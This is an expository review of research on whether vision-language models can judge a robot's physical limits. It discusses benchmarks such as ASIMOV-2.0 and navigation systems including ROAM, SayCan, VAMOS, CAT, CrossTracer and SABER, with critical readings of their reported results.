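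Every picture contained at least one forbidden object, and the researchers designed the scenes to be hard, so the 38.6 per cent violation rate is not the share of mistakes a robot would make in an ordinary kitchen. The measure also counts only false positives, so a model that pointed at nothing would score a perfect zero. Most importantly for legged robots, the list of limits covers constraints such as payload, grippers, workspace and temperature, but has no category for steps, slopes or ground. ASIMOV-2.0 is therefore good evidence about misjudgments that end in a dropped load, but little evidence about those that end in a fall.

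Training can also lower the violation rate. The researchers took a Gemini model made for robotics and trained it on 200 further pairs, with worked answers that listed every object in the picture and marked each as allowed or forbidden before pointing. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward and penalty, to penalise any point on a forbidden object. The trained model had a lower violation rate than all the major models, and its pointing accuracy did not change significantly, so it had not simply stopped pointing. It needed few examples, which suggests that the original model already had much of the necessary knowledge but was failing to check each object against the limit. However, the new examples came from the same generator as the test, so the gain may be smaller on real photographs.

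These figures come from September 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Google introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, describes the test as necessary but insufficient because it checks how a model behaves under test conditions but does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

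### Path planning and a fire evacuation

*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a symposium paper from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tested whether high scores hide dangerous decisions. For path planning, each model was given small maps drawn in text characters, with symbols for the start, the goal, obstacles and free space, and asked for a safe route. Some maps also had cells marked as unknown. Each model ran 100 times on each map, so the percentages show how consistently it handles that map, not how well it would do on 100 different ones. The maps also don't represent a robot's body, because whatever is moving occupies a single cell.

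GPT-5 found a valid route every time on the three fully known maps and on one map with unknown cells. It scored 93 per cent on a map where the goal could be reached only by crossing at least one unknown cell. There, a model could succeed either by assuming that the unknown cell was passable and crossing it, or by assuming that it was impassable and reporting that no path existed. GPT-5 reported no path in 27 runs, so about 66 of its 93 successes must have crossed unknown cells. On the map where it could avoid the unknown cells, it had declared them impassable in all 100 runs, so its assumption usually changed when the goal depended on it. That is acceptable in a puzzle, but a robot that treats unseen ground as passable whenever its task requires it will eventually walk into a hole.

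Some of GPT-5's failures were diagonal moves, which the rules prohibited. These errors matter more for a physical robot than they appear to on a text map, because whether a robot can move diagonally past the corner of an obstacle depends on how wide it is.

In the evacuation test, the model was told what lay in each of four directions in a burning building and had to choose one. All five language models chose correctly every time in the easy version. The harder version added a remark that the user's important thesis materials were in the lab. Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit in all 100 runs. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the exit in 67 runs, a professor's office in 32 and a server room in one. GPT-5 chose correctly 100 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 98 per cent.

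This question doesn't involve the robot's body either, so the model got its priorities wrong rather than misjudging an affordance. The error is still serious, because the question was easy and the model had all the information it needed. Han and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always safer. Their evidence supports that claim, but not the stronger one that models are getting worse. The drop comes from one prompt repeated 100 times, and on the harder of the fully known maps, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 73 runs, while its predecessor succeeded in none. A company that replaces the model in a working robot would therefore have to repeat its safety tests, including those the old model passed every time.

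## The view that a general model can judge once it is told about the body

One answer to these failures is that the models already have enough general knowledge, and engineers only have to give them the right information. On this view, if a program supplies a short body profile with the camera image, the model can apply that knowledge to a robot it was never trained on. Jindal and colleagues' success with only 200 training examples fits this view.

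### Why a description might be enough

The best argument for the view comes from remote control. Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, point out that a person with no experience of a legged robot can steer it through complex terrain. They conclude that the robot can already move well enough and that the hard part is deciding where to go. The operator cannot feel the robot's body and knows its limits only from a briefing or from looking at its legs. If that is enough for a person, first-hand experience of a body can't be strictly necessary for judging what it can do.

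The comparison is imperfect because an operator sees the robot's first stumbles and adjusts, and also has decades of practice with a human body. A program could add recent stumbles to the model's prompt, but it could not give the model that practice.

A profile is also quick to change. An engineer could lower the quadruped's step limit in a minute whenever it picks up a parcel. Many older systems instead learn which ground is passable from the robot's own slips, bumps and collisions. Miki and colleagues argue that these systems struggle on unfamiliar terrain and need retraining for a new robot or new operating conditions. Some hazards, such as lakes, could also disable a robot the first time it walked into them, and a robot could not learn what a roadworks sign means by walking.

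### A body profile in the prompt

The simplest mechanism is a list of facts about the robot. A profile for the quadruped with the parcel might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Quadruped |
| Size | 90 cm long, 45 cm wide, 60 cm high |
| Weight | 50 kg, plus an 8 kg parcel on its back |
| Highest step | 15 cm with this load |
| Steepest slope | 20 degrees when dry |
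| Cannot do | Press buttons, cross water |

To judge whether the robot can climb the stairs ahead, the VLM has to look up the robot's step limit, estimate the height of the risers from the image and compare the two. Risers 17 cm high exceed the limit, so the answer is no. If the engineer changes the limit to 20 cm, the answer for the same photograph becomes yes.

A large model can easily find the entry in the robot's profile and compare two numbers. Su and colleagues found that models rarely contradict the profile, and Jones and colleagues at Bristol found that a profile narrows the answers models give. Models have more difficulty estimating the height of a stair riser from a photograph.

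The list is also incomplete because it doesn't mention a loose mat at the top of the stairs. Here the view depends on the model's general knowledge, since the model would have to infer from "quadruped" and "50 kg" that a foot pushing backwards could send the mat sliding.

### The dialogue method of 2024

In *Which objects help me to act effectively?*, Kemmeren, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT 3.5 to reason in text and Grounding DINO, a vision model that draws boxes around whatever a text prompt names, to search the images. In their main example, a quadruped needs something to climb on for a better view.

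1. The program tells the language model that it is a quadruped of a certain weight and height, and that it wants to climb on something safely and reliably.
2. The language model names objects that might serve, such as a box or a bench.
3. The vision model looks for those objects in the robot's camera images. The researchers set its confidence threshold low, at 0.3, so that it would miss few candidates.
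4. The language model picks out the properties that matter. For standing on an object, its material matters and its colour doesn't.
5. The program asks about each combination in turn, for example whether the robot can stand on a metal box safely and reliably, and reads the reply as a yes or a no.
6. The vision model searches the images again for the approved combinations and returns their positions.

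The researchers tried this with a small robot, 25 cm high and weighing 5 kg, and a large one, 50 cm high and weighing 50 kg. The method classed a book and a wooden stool as things the small robot could stand on but the large one could not, which is sensible. Other answers were strange. According to the method, both robots could stand on a plastic box but not a metal one, on a metal bench but not a wooden one, and on a ladder. In a separate test of different goals, it suggested standing on a bottle to gain height. The answers depended on the body but were not reliably right, and the comparison of the two robots did not include a check of which objects would actually hold them.

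The vision model was also poor at recognising materials. Its average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, was 0.27 for combinations such as "paper box", and further training raised it to 0.42. Even so, adding the material to a search by object name helped. With eight distracting images, the right object ranked about 70th by name alone and higher than 9th with the material included.

Both models are now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the division of labour is still in use. Miki and colleagues also describe the robot to one model in words and use another to find things in the image.

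### Terrain labels with numbers attached

Their system, ROAM, runs on ANYmal D, a quadruped with depth cameras and a laser scanner. Every ten seconds, it sends images from the front and rear cameras to a VLM, which in the field tests was an early version of GPT-4 with vision. The prompt describes the robot as able to handle uneven surfaces such as stairs and rocky paths, but unable to cross water or leap over large obstacles. It asks for five to ten labels, such as "gravel_path" or "grass", with three values for each:

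- *Risk* runs from 0 for safe to 1 for dangerous.
- *Steppable* is 1 if a foot may land there and 0 if it may not.
- *Preferred area* is 1 for the ground the robot should choose and 0 for the rest.

The three values can differ for the same piece of ground. A farmer's pasture beside a trail may be steppable and fairly safe, but the robot should still keep off it.

The VLM does not say where the grass is. A second network does that about six times a second, by giving every pixel a probability for each label and for a catch-all label, "other". The program then averages the VLM's values using those probabilities as weights. Miki and colleagues give an example in which the path has a risk of 0.1, grass 0.5, and the lake and "other" 1.0 each:

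risk of a pixel = 0.1 × P(path) + 0.5 × P(grass) + 1.0 × P(lake) + 1.0 × P(other).

Anything the VLM has not named therefore counts as fully risky. The program adds these values to a map of ground heights that covers 8 by 8 metres in 4 cm cells. A navigation policy uses the heights, risks and preferences to set the robot's speed and direction, while the locomotion policy uses the heights and steppable values to place its feet. The researchers trained both policies in simulation.

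Suppose the robot has to reach a point across a small bay, and a planner adds up the risk over every metre of each route. The route lengths are invented, and the risks come from the example.

| Route | Length | Risk per metre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the bay on the path | 12 m | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Across the grass | 6 m | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Through the shallows | 4 m | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The planner picks the path, although it is three times as long as the route through the water. If the profile described an amphibious robot and the VLM lowered the lake's risk to 0.2, the water route would total 0.8 and the planner would choose it. This is how a description of the body is supposed to change a route. ROAM's navigation policy doesn't add up risks this way, but Miki and colleagues did use a least-cost planner when they tested the labels on still images.

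The same sum shows how the chain can fail even when the VLM judges correctly. Suppose the second network gives the shallow edge of the lake an 80 per cent probability of being path and a 20 per cent probability of being lake. The edge's risk becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.28, the water route totals 1.12, and the planner sends the robot into the lake. The VLM still rates the lake as dangerous, but the second network has classified those pixels mostly as path.

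Miki and colleagues chose labels because VLMs are poor at drawing routes. On 27 still images, the planner working from labels kept 99.1 per cent of its route inside areas people had marked as safe. When the VLM had to give the route as pixel coordinates, the best result was 71.4 per cent, worse than a straight line to the goal (90.0 per cent).

### Two hikes in the Alps

The researchers took the robot on a 10.1 km hike near Zermatt, with a descent of 1,220 m, and on a 2.38 km trail around a lake, the Seealpsee. It walked without human help for 96.7 per cent of the time near Zermatt and 97.5 per cent at the Seealpsee. Operators had to step in five times. Miki and colleagues attribute four of these to the network that locates labels in the image and none to the VLM's labels or values. At the Seealpsee, the shallow edge of the water blended into the bank, much as in the invented case. Near Zermatt,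 the VLM correctly rated a fence as high risk, but the network failed to locate it and the robot walked into it. Later, the network failed to distinguish a new path from the rocks around it, and the robot headed for a cliff until an operator took over.

The fifth intervention was at a narrow turnstile-style gate, which the team had to carry the robot over. Miki and colleagues attributed this to "physical factors", which is fair as an account of their software. It was also the only one of the five interventions about whether the robot's body would fit, and the robot description did not include a width for the VLM to compare with the gate.

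Shorter trials showed the benefit of general knowledge. When the researchers laid a mannequin across the robot's way, ROAM avoided it in all ten trials, while a system that used only the shape of the ground hit it every time. With the mannequin in random postures, ROAM touched it lightly in three of ten trials. In another test, a sign warned of roadworks and told walkers to keep off the path. The VLM raised the gravel path's risk value and rated the grass as the better route, then reversed both ratings after a second sign marked the end of the works.

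The results are impressive for a model with no special training on the robot or the places. But the team made each hike only once, and an operator had already set the route on a map that included Swiss hiking paths, so the robot was mostly following ground that people can walk on. The share of time without help is also a poor measure of how bad an error could have been, since the one near the cliff might have destroyed the robot.

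The hikes also don't show how much the body profile contributed. The researchers later tested this, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the VLM, by replacing the profile with a generic one that did not mention legs, stairs or water. They measured the overlap between the model's risk map and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The score fell only from 0.827 to 0.819 on 372 simulated scenes, and from 0.904 to 0.878 on 12 photographs with signs.

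One explanation is that the model's default assumptions about a careful robot already suit ANYmal. Another is that the test could not detect the benefit of a profile, because each image had a single correct map and the model never had to give different answers for different bodies. Replacing the VLM's labels with a fixed list of 55 labels and values lowered the scores far more, to 0.665 and 0.612. So ROAM is good evidence that a VLM has useful knowledge of terrain, but much weaker evidence that a profile makes it apply that knowledge to one particular body.

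### What developers claim for newer models

The French company Mistral AI released Robostral Navigate, a model made for robots, in July 2026. The model takes an instruction and images from one ordinary camera, and points to the place in the image where the robot should go next. Mistral AI claims in *Introducing Robostral Navigate* that the model runs on wheeled, legged and flying robots and generalises across robot sizes.

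*Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 77.4 per cent on R2R-CE, a simulated test of following directions through unfamiliar buildings, up from 76.6 per cent in the announcement. The rate is 75.1 per cent on RxR-CE, which has longer instructions and routes. The developers produced all these scores themselves. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 3 m of the goal, and a pathfinder built into the simulator moves it between the points the model chooses. The scores therefore measure whether the model understands directions and recognises places, but not whether a particular body fits along the route.

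The design also departs from the view that a general model should judge once it has a description of the body. In Robostral Navigate, the large model receives only the instruction and the images, and it chooses points for the robot to move to. A second, much smaller model receives the robot's height and radius and turns each point into a short path. The large model could in principle point through a 70 cm gap for a robot 90 cm wide and leave the small model to find a way round. The developers varied the simulated robots during training, from 0.4 to 1.8 m in height and from 0.15 to 0.45 m in radius, which should make the system less dependent on one body. They also ran the same trained models on two real robots of very different shape, but both have wheels, so the demonstration doesn't support the claim about legs and flight.

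The ACE-Brain Team's *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) describes a single model that is meant to perceive, plan, move the robot and monitor its own progress. The team reports that the model beats its previous one on 14 of 18 tests of spatial perception and grounding (tying words to places in an image). It also tested the model on navigation, manipulation and progress estimation, among other tasks. A model can locate a handle or estimate a distance well without being able to judge whether a given robot can use the result, so high scores on the spatial and grounding tests are at most indirect evidence that it can make that judgment.

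The ACE-Brain team also compares its model with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a version of Google's embodied reasoning (ER) model. The team credits Google's model with object perception, spatial understanding, task planning and manipulation, but not navigation. The comparison is a competitor's reading of public material and consists of ticks and crosses, with no measured results.

Some tests, including CapNav and ASIMOV-2.0, check whether a model's judgments fit the body it has been told about. CapNav comes from researchers who are independent of most of the companies whose models they might test. ASIMOV-2.0 covers payload and gripper limits, but Google DeepMind built it, so Gemini's results on it come from the model's own developer.

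### Height, slope and wetness

The obvious objection to terrain labels is that they leave out details that determine whether a robot falls. "Stairs" covers both 13 cm and 18 cm risers, and "grass" covers both a lawn and a steep bank under tall growth. Neither label indicates whether the surface is wet. ROAM adds to the problem by prompting the VLM to use simple labels and leave out weather, because the second network has trouble locating elaborate labels.

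Supporters of the view can reply that the model's knowledge may be more detailed than the crude label. The VLM can assign the same label a different risk in each scene, and on one route from indoors to outdoors it changed the risk it assigned to grass according to the grass's height. An engineer can also ask the model about height directly.

Miki and colleagues tested this view independently of Google on three generations of its Gemini models. They took 27 photographs of staircases with measured risers of 13 to 18 cm, and added a rule to the robot description that risers above a certain height were unsafe. With the limit at 10 cm, Gemini 3.0 and 3.5 correctly rejected every staircase, while Gemini 2.5 often rated them as low risk. But every riser was higher than 10 cm, so a model that always rejected stairs would also have scored perfectly.

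The 15 cm limit was a better test because some of the stairs were climbable. Gemini 2.5 rated every staircase as low risk. The two newer models rejected all the stairs of 17 and 18 cm but repeatedly accepted risers of 15.5 to 16 cm, which exceed the limit. When asked only for the riser height, Gemini 2.5 was off by about 1.8 cm on average, and the newer two by about 0.7 cm. Estimates for the same staircase also changed with the camera's position and field of view.

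Since the average error is only 0.7 cm, a simple remedy could be to state a lower limit than the real one. If the robot can climb 15 cm and the profile gives 13 cm, slightly underestimating a stair's height no longer leads to a fall, but the robot refuses some stairs it could have climbed. The margin may also be less safe than it looks, because some errors were as large as a few centimetres and the models' estimates tended to drift towards the limit given in the prompt.

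The reply remains untested for slopes. The added rule mentioned them, but all the photographs showed stairs. Wetness is even harder to judge, because a photograph may show a shine on a metal tread, but grip also depends on the robot's feet and how hard they push. Miki and colleagues accept that telling thin ice, deep mud and loose gravel apart depends heavily on physical contact. Typical VLMs receive no signals from the robot's feet or joints, so asking them a better question doesn't help when the image doesn't contain the answer.

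ROAM's design reflects these limits. It uses the map of ground heights and the two policies, not the VLM, to decide whether the robot can climb a step a centimetre higher than the last one. The policies learned what the robot's legs can do from simulated movement.

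## The view that a robot must learn its limits from its own movement

ROAM relies on policies trained on steps to handle a step's exact height, and some researchers would treat every physical limit that way. They hold that what a robot can do depends on its body and controller, so engineers have to measure it by letting the robot try, in simulation or in the real world.

One argument for this view is that nobody can read a body profile entry such as "highest step: 15 cm" off the robot's legs or the neural network that moves them. Warren could calculate a limit for people because he assumed one way of climbing. A learned locomotion policy may climb in a way no engineer chose, so if the 15 cm is accurate, somebody probably found it by trial. The profile reduces those trials to one number and loses whatever they showed about narrow treads or diagonal approaches.

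Trials also estimate the probability of a fall, so the robot's owner can decide how many falls to accept. But to be 95 per cent confident that a robot falls on fewer than one climb in a hundred, an engineer needs about 300 climbs without a fall, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That is a lot of climbs for a real robot, but a simulator can run thousands of copies at once without damaging any hardware.

### Usefulness multiplied by success

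SayCan, which Google researchers built for a one-armed kitchen robot, was an early system to combine this idea with a large language model. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a spilt drink, for which a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner. The suggestion is reasonable but doesn't help a robot that cannot use one.

SayCan restricts the language model to a list of skills that the robot has practised, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge". For every skill, the language model supplies the probability that the label is the right next step for the instruction, and a learned function supplies the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current situation. The program multiplies the two probabilities and runs the skill with the highest product. It then adds that skill's label to the text and scores the list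 again, repeating this until the label "done" scores highest.

The second number is what reinforcement learning calls a value function, an estimate of the total reward the robot can expect from here on. Ahn and colleagues gave an attempt a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so

expected reward = 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success).

The equality holds if training does not discount later rewards. Under this definition, an affordance is a probability estimated from the robot's own attempts.

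Suppose someone has spilt a drink and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, three of the skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model rates picking up the sponge highest because it works from text alone and has no information about where the sponge is. That skill has a low chance of success, so the robot looks for a sponge instead. Once it has found one, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and the robot would choose that skill next.

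Human raters judged 84 per cent of SayCan's plans correct over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. The figure was 67 per cent when the program used usefulness alone, and 74 per cent when the language model wrote freely and the program matched each step to the nearest skill. The share of wrong plans was half that of the usefulness-only version, but these figures do not support Ahn and colleagues' description of the gain as nearly doubling performance. The robot carried out 74 per cent of instructions in the mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and 60 per cent in the real office kitchen.

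The biggest gain came on eleven "embodiment" instructions, where correct plans rose from two (18 per cent) to seven (64 per cent). These instructions tested whether the system took account of the current state of the robot and the room, such as whether the robot had already picked up the can. They did not test whether it took account of the body's size or strength, so SayCan is better evidence that practice teaches a robot what is possible now than what its body can never do. The learned estimates were also often wrong, and accounted for 35 per cent of all errors.

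### A planner that proposes and a function that chooses

SayCan picks from a short list of skills, but a robot crossing a park has to choose among any number of paths. *VAMOS* (Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) adapted the division of labour to navigation. One of the researchers writes on a web page about *VAMOS* that they started from the idea that a robot can often work out where it should go without knowing whether its body can get there.

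They also had a practical reason. Large collections of recorded robot journeys mix different bodies, so a path up a staircase is a good example for a quadruped and a bad one for a rover. A single model that learns from both gets contradictory lessons. VAMOS therefore uses the mixed recordings only to learn where robots generally go, and learns each body's limits separately:

1. A VLM with three billion parameters, which the team trained further on 29.8 hours of recorded journeys, receives a camera image and the position of the goal. It outputs a path as five points in the image, and the program samples several such paths.
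2. The program projects each path onto the ground.
3. A laser scanner and depth cameras supply an elevation map, which is a grid of ground heights around the robot.
4. An affordance function, *F*, scores the points along each path for this particular robot.
5. The robot follows part of the chosen path and then plans again.

*F* is a small neural network. It takes an elevation map *M*, a position (*x*, *y*) and one of eight headings *a*, and estimates the probability that this locomotion policy can cross that point in that direction. The heading is necessary because a robot may be able to go down a ledge but not up it.

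The training data come from rollouts, in which a simulator lets the policy run and records what happens. The team generated 1,000 pieces of terrain, each 10 metres square, with stairs, ramps, mounds, terraces and mixtures of these. For each attempt, the simulator puts the robot somewhere on the terrain and commands it to move in some direction. The attempt fails if the robot makes too little headway, drops too fast or tilts by more than 45 degrees. Each result *s* is 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training adjusts *F* to reduce the average of

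−[*s* log *F* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *F*)].

This penalty is large when *F* is confident and wrong. If 80 out of 100 attempts succeed at places that look the same on the map, the average penalty is lowest at *F* = 0.8, so training moves *F* toward the observed success rate.

A path's score is the lowest value of *F* along it, because one impassable point blocks the whole path. This works well for a wall or a staircase, but less well for many small risks. A path with five points at 0.9 scores 0.9, but if the risks are independent, the robot gets through only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent of the time.

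### One choice for two robots

Suppose the planner proposes two paths to a raised floor, one up some stairs and one up a ramp beside them. The scores in this example are invented.

| Robot | Path | *F* at five points | Path's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legged | Stairs | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.91, 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Legged | Ramp | 0.98, 0.94, 0.86, 0.93, 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Wheeled | Stairs | 0.98, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04, 0.98 | 0.03 |
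| Wheeled | Ramp | 0.98, 0.92, 0.90, 0.93, 0.98 | 0.90 |

If each robot follows the path with the highest score, the legged robot takes the stairs and the wheeled robot takes the ramp. Both started with the same two paths, and only *F* differed.

VAMOS can also pick a path at random, weighting each one by exp(score/β), where a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. With β = 0.2, the wheeled robot would choose the stairs about 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent with β = 1. β therefore needs to be small wherever a bad path would make the robot fall.

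### Results with and without the affordance function

Guaman Castro and colleagues set up this same choice with real robots, using Spot, a quadruped from Boston Dynamics, and Hound, a wheeled research robot that cannot climb stairs. In a separate test, an obstacle stood between a single robot and its goal. Every figure in the table is out of ten runs.

| Test | Successes without *F* | Successes with *F* |
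|---|---|---|
| Stairs or ramp, Spot | 10 | 10 |
| Stairs or ramp, Hound | 6 | 9 |
| Obstacle in the way | 2 | 6 |

Without *F*, both robots headed for the stairs in four runs and the ramp in six, as expected when the planner has no information about the robot's body. With *F*, Hound took the ramp nine times and failed the one time it took the stairs. ViPlanner, an earlier system that learned to plan from geometry and terrain types, succeeded every time with Spot and never with Hound.

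These results favour *F*, but ten runs is a small sample. If *F* made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven for Hound and one time in twelve for the obstacle. Before the stairs-and-ramp test, the team had also trained the planner further on 50 photographs from each robot at that site, each marked with one path up the stairs and one up the ramp, so that it would propose both. The test therefore shows that *F* can choose well when the planner proposes a good path, but not that the planner will propose one at a new site. In the obstacle test, the team made the planner's sampling much more random than on its normal courses, which probably lowered the success rate without *F*.

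The complete system, VAMOS, also ran on six real courses, five times each: a hallway, a dim atrium, a cluttered lab, a campus route with a seven-step staircase, a forest path and a descent past vines that could snare a foot. VAMOS succeeded in 90 per cent of the runs, ViPlanner in 67 per cent, and a conventional geometric planner in 53 per cent. Some successful runs needed an operator to step in. The comparison shows that the whole design works outdoors, but not how much *F* contributed, because VAMOS also had a different planner.

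*F* learned the limits of a different controller from the one that moved the real Spot, which is awkward for the view that limits belong to a particular controller. Guaman Castro and colleagues used Spot's built-in controller on the real robot but trained their own substitute policy for simulation. They reply that the substitute is a good proxy for a capable all-terrain policy, and Spot's results give this some support. But Spot succeeded on both the stairs and the ramp even without *F*, so that test could not reveal an error in *F*'s scores. A substitute is most likely to mislead near the limit, for example on a step that one controller can just manage and the other cannot.

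### Putting the body into the perception network

Three systems from 2026 try to improve on this design. In *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments*, Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) object that VAMOS considers the robot's body only in a late filtering step, after perception. Their system, CAT, considers the body earlier, using one network to produce a separate map of passable ground for each robot.

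A ready-made vision model first estimates how likely each pixel is to show each of ten terrain types. Each robot has ten scores for how well it copes with those types, and the program multiplies each likelihood by the matching score. If a pixel is 70 per cent likely to be stairs, the result is 0.07 for the wheeled robot, which scores 0.1 on stairs, and 0.63 for the legged one, which scores 0.9. These results guide the network as it processes the image. Each pixel's final score depends on how closely its features match a stored pattern for ground that this robot can cross.

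CAT learns mainly from journeys that real robots made, which avoids the differences between simulation and the real world. But recorded journeys contain few failures, because operators keep robots away from places where they would fall. CAT's training also treats ground outside the marked passable areas as bad, although the robot might have crossed some of it easily. Simulated rollouts provide better evidence of what the robot can't do, because a simulator can send it into a wall.

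A VLM writes the list of ten scores from a description of the robot and some sample images, not from the robot's movement, much as the body-profile view would suggest. Capezzuto and colleagues reply that the list is only a rough starting point and that the network mostly fits the recorded journeys. That cannot be true for one of CAT's four robot types, which has no recorded journeys.

CAT was tested on NaviTrace, a benchmark in which people have drawn suitable routes on photographs for different bodies. Switching CAT from its wheeled to its legged setting raised the average score on legged routes by 14.2 per cent, from 0.639 to 0.730, but raised it on wheeled routes by only 2.8 per cent. This difference makes sense, since a legged robot can usually walk wherever a wheeled one can drive. It is more worrying that CAT's wheeled setting gave the legged routes 0.639, not far below the 0.708 it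 gave the wheeled robot's own routes.

A stricter measure compares ground that only one robot's route crosses with ground that only the other's crosses. The score is how often the map ranks the right one higher, so guessing would give 0.5. CAT scored 0.567 with the wheeled setting and 0.540 with the legged one. When the researchers replaced the list with the same value for every terrain, it still scored 0.543 and 0.517. Flat ground suits both robots, which partly explains the low legged score but not the low wheeled one.

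In real trials, Spot completed a forest route without a collision in all ten runs, and TerraSentia, a small wheeled robot, avoided a staircase in seven out of ten. Capezzuto and colleagues attribute the three failures to a simple path follower that cut across ground the map had correctly marked as impassable. The explanation is plausible, but it also shows that a correct map does not protect a robot if its path follower does not stay on passable ground. The two robots were given different routes, so the trials do not show how either would have performed with the other's setting.

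### Correcting a path for the body

VAMOS can only choose among the ten paths its planner offers. If all ten cross a flight of stairs, it still picks one, even though the wheeled robot can't follow any of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *CrossTracer* and use a second network to move the path instead.

The first network proposes a path of eight points in the image without any information about the body. The second receives the image, the path and the type of robot, and predicts a shift for each point:

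final path = proposed path + correction for this robot.

In image coordinates that run from −1 to 1, a correction of (0.35, 0.05) moves a point on the stairs at (0.10, −0.20) to (0.45, −0.15), which might be on the ramp. A cap on the size of the correction keeps the path close to the original goal, but it also prevents the network from moving the point to a ramp on the far side of the image.

CrossTracer scored 45.68 on NaviTrace, compared with 22.56 without the second network and 35.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the gain from the second network may have little to do with the body. The network raised the scores for people, legged robots and wheeled robots by almost the same amount, between 23.6 and 24.9 points, which would also happen if it simply drew better paths for all three. Giving it the wrong robot type would help show whether the gain depends on the body.

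Wang and colleagues also ran four tasks five times each on both a wheeled and a legged robot. Their system succeeded in 65 per cent of runs on the wheeled robot and 70 per cent on the legged one, compared with 40 and 45 per cent for OmniVLA. OmniVLA is a separate navigation model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the correction either.

CrossTracer is only indirect evidence for the view that robots must learn by trying, because its correction network learned from paths that a planning program drew. The program used hand-set costs, which specify how difficult each type of surface is for each type of robot to cross. The network also shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels. With a camera that covers 60 degrees vertically, a 17 cm riser ten metres away would be about one pixel high. A network with that input can learn that wheeled robots should avoid stairs, but it can hardly learn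 that a robot can climb a 15 cm step and not a 17 cm one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that setting the costs by hand takes expertise for each new robot, and name learning from the robot's own interactions as future work.

### Telling the legs what they may touch

Every system so far leaves the placing of feet and wheels to a lower controller. *SABER* (Palanivelu, Sze and colleagues, 2026) argues that a path planner can send a quadruped round a fragile pipe, but if the robot has to step over the pipe, the controller moving its legs must avoid touching it. A locomotion policy that receives only ground heights cannot learn which objects to avoid, however long it trains, because a fragile box and a concrete block of the same shape give it identical inputs.

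SABER therefore adds a mark to each cell of the height map, which is 1 if the robot must not touch that spot and 0 if it may. The map covers 2 metres by 1 metre in 5 cm cells, and each cell also has a position and a height. In simulation, the policy loses reward whenever a foot or shin touches a cell marked 1. Some training terrains contain identically shaped stones with different marks, so the policy cannot succeed by avoiding everything that sticks up.

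The network also uses attention, which scores each patch of the map and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. SABER adds a learned amount to the score of each marked patch, based on the patch's distance from the nearest foot. In the part of the network where this effect is strongest, the added amount reaches about −9 at 45 cm from a foot. Because the weights depend on the exponential of the score, this divides the patch's weight by roughly 8,000 relative to the others.

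In ten-second simulated runs on the hardest terrain, the robot's feet touched forbidden ground an average of 1.04 times per run under SABER, and 13.51 times under a policy without the marks or the penalties for touching marked ground. Both policies kept the robot upright for the full ten seconds in about 90 per cent of runs. Removing only the extra attention term from SABER raised the average to 1.61 contacts, an increase of 55 per cent. The advantage of the marks is too large to doubt. The 55 per cent increase is less certain because each version started training from the same random seed, and repeating the training with other seeds could change it.

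The researchers then put the policy on a Unitree B2, a large quadruped. It stepped on concrete rails while avoiding cardboard boxes of similar height, and cleared a pipe 30 cm high. On a tiled walkway with strips of grass between the tiles, it kept to the tiles when the marks were on and stepped on the grass when they were off. That comparison holds the robot, the policy and the ground constant, so it isolates the effect of the marks better than most demonstrations do, although a person was steering with a joystick.

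SABER learns from its own movement how to keep its feet off marked ground, but not which ground to mark. People decided to forbid grass and pipes, and trained a vision network on more than 6,000 labelled images to find them. The marks express permission rather than ability, since the robot could stand on the grass perfectly well. Palanivelu and colleagues add that the restriction is soft, so a strong enough speed command can still drive the robot across forbidden ground when there is no permitted way through.

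### Ice, glass and new controllers

Their argument about identical inputs also applies to *F*. An elevation map doesn't include friction, so a dry ramp and an icy ramp of the same shape give *F* the same input. Varying the friction in the simulator would not solve this. Suppose the robot gets up a dry ramp 98 per cent of the time and an icy one 40 per cent of the time, and one simulated ramp in ten is icy. At best, *F* would return the average, 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40 ≈ 0.92, for both. That estimate is slightly too low for the dry ramp and dangerously high for the icy one.

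Glass causes a different error. A laser beam can pass through a glass door, so the map may show clear floor there, and *F* will rate that floor as safe. The map can also be wrong about soft ground. Palanivelu and colleagues note that deep snow, soft vegetation and foam blocks appear as solid surfaces on the height map used by an earlier walking policy from Miki's group. That policy corrects its estimate using feedback from the robot's legs, but only after a foot has sunk in.

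In VAMOS, detecting hazards that do not show in the ground's shape is left to the VLM, since it works from the camera image. But the VLM affects only which paths are proposed, and those paths are then scored only by their chance of success. Suppose it proposes nine paths round a frozen pond and one across it. The nine all cross a kerb and score 0.88, while the path over the flat ice scores 0.97. If the robot follows the highest score, it walks onto the pond, even though nine of the ten proposed paths avoided it. SayCan would have kept some of the VLM's preference, because it multiplies the chance of success by usefulness.

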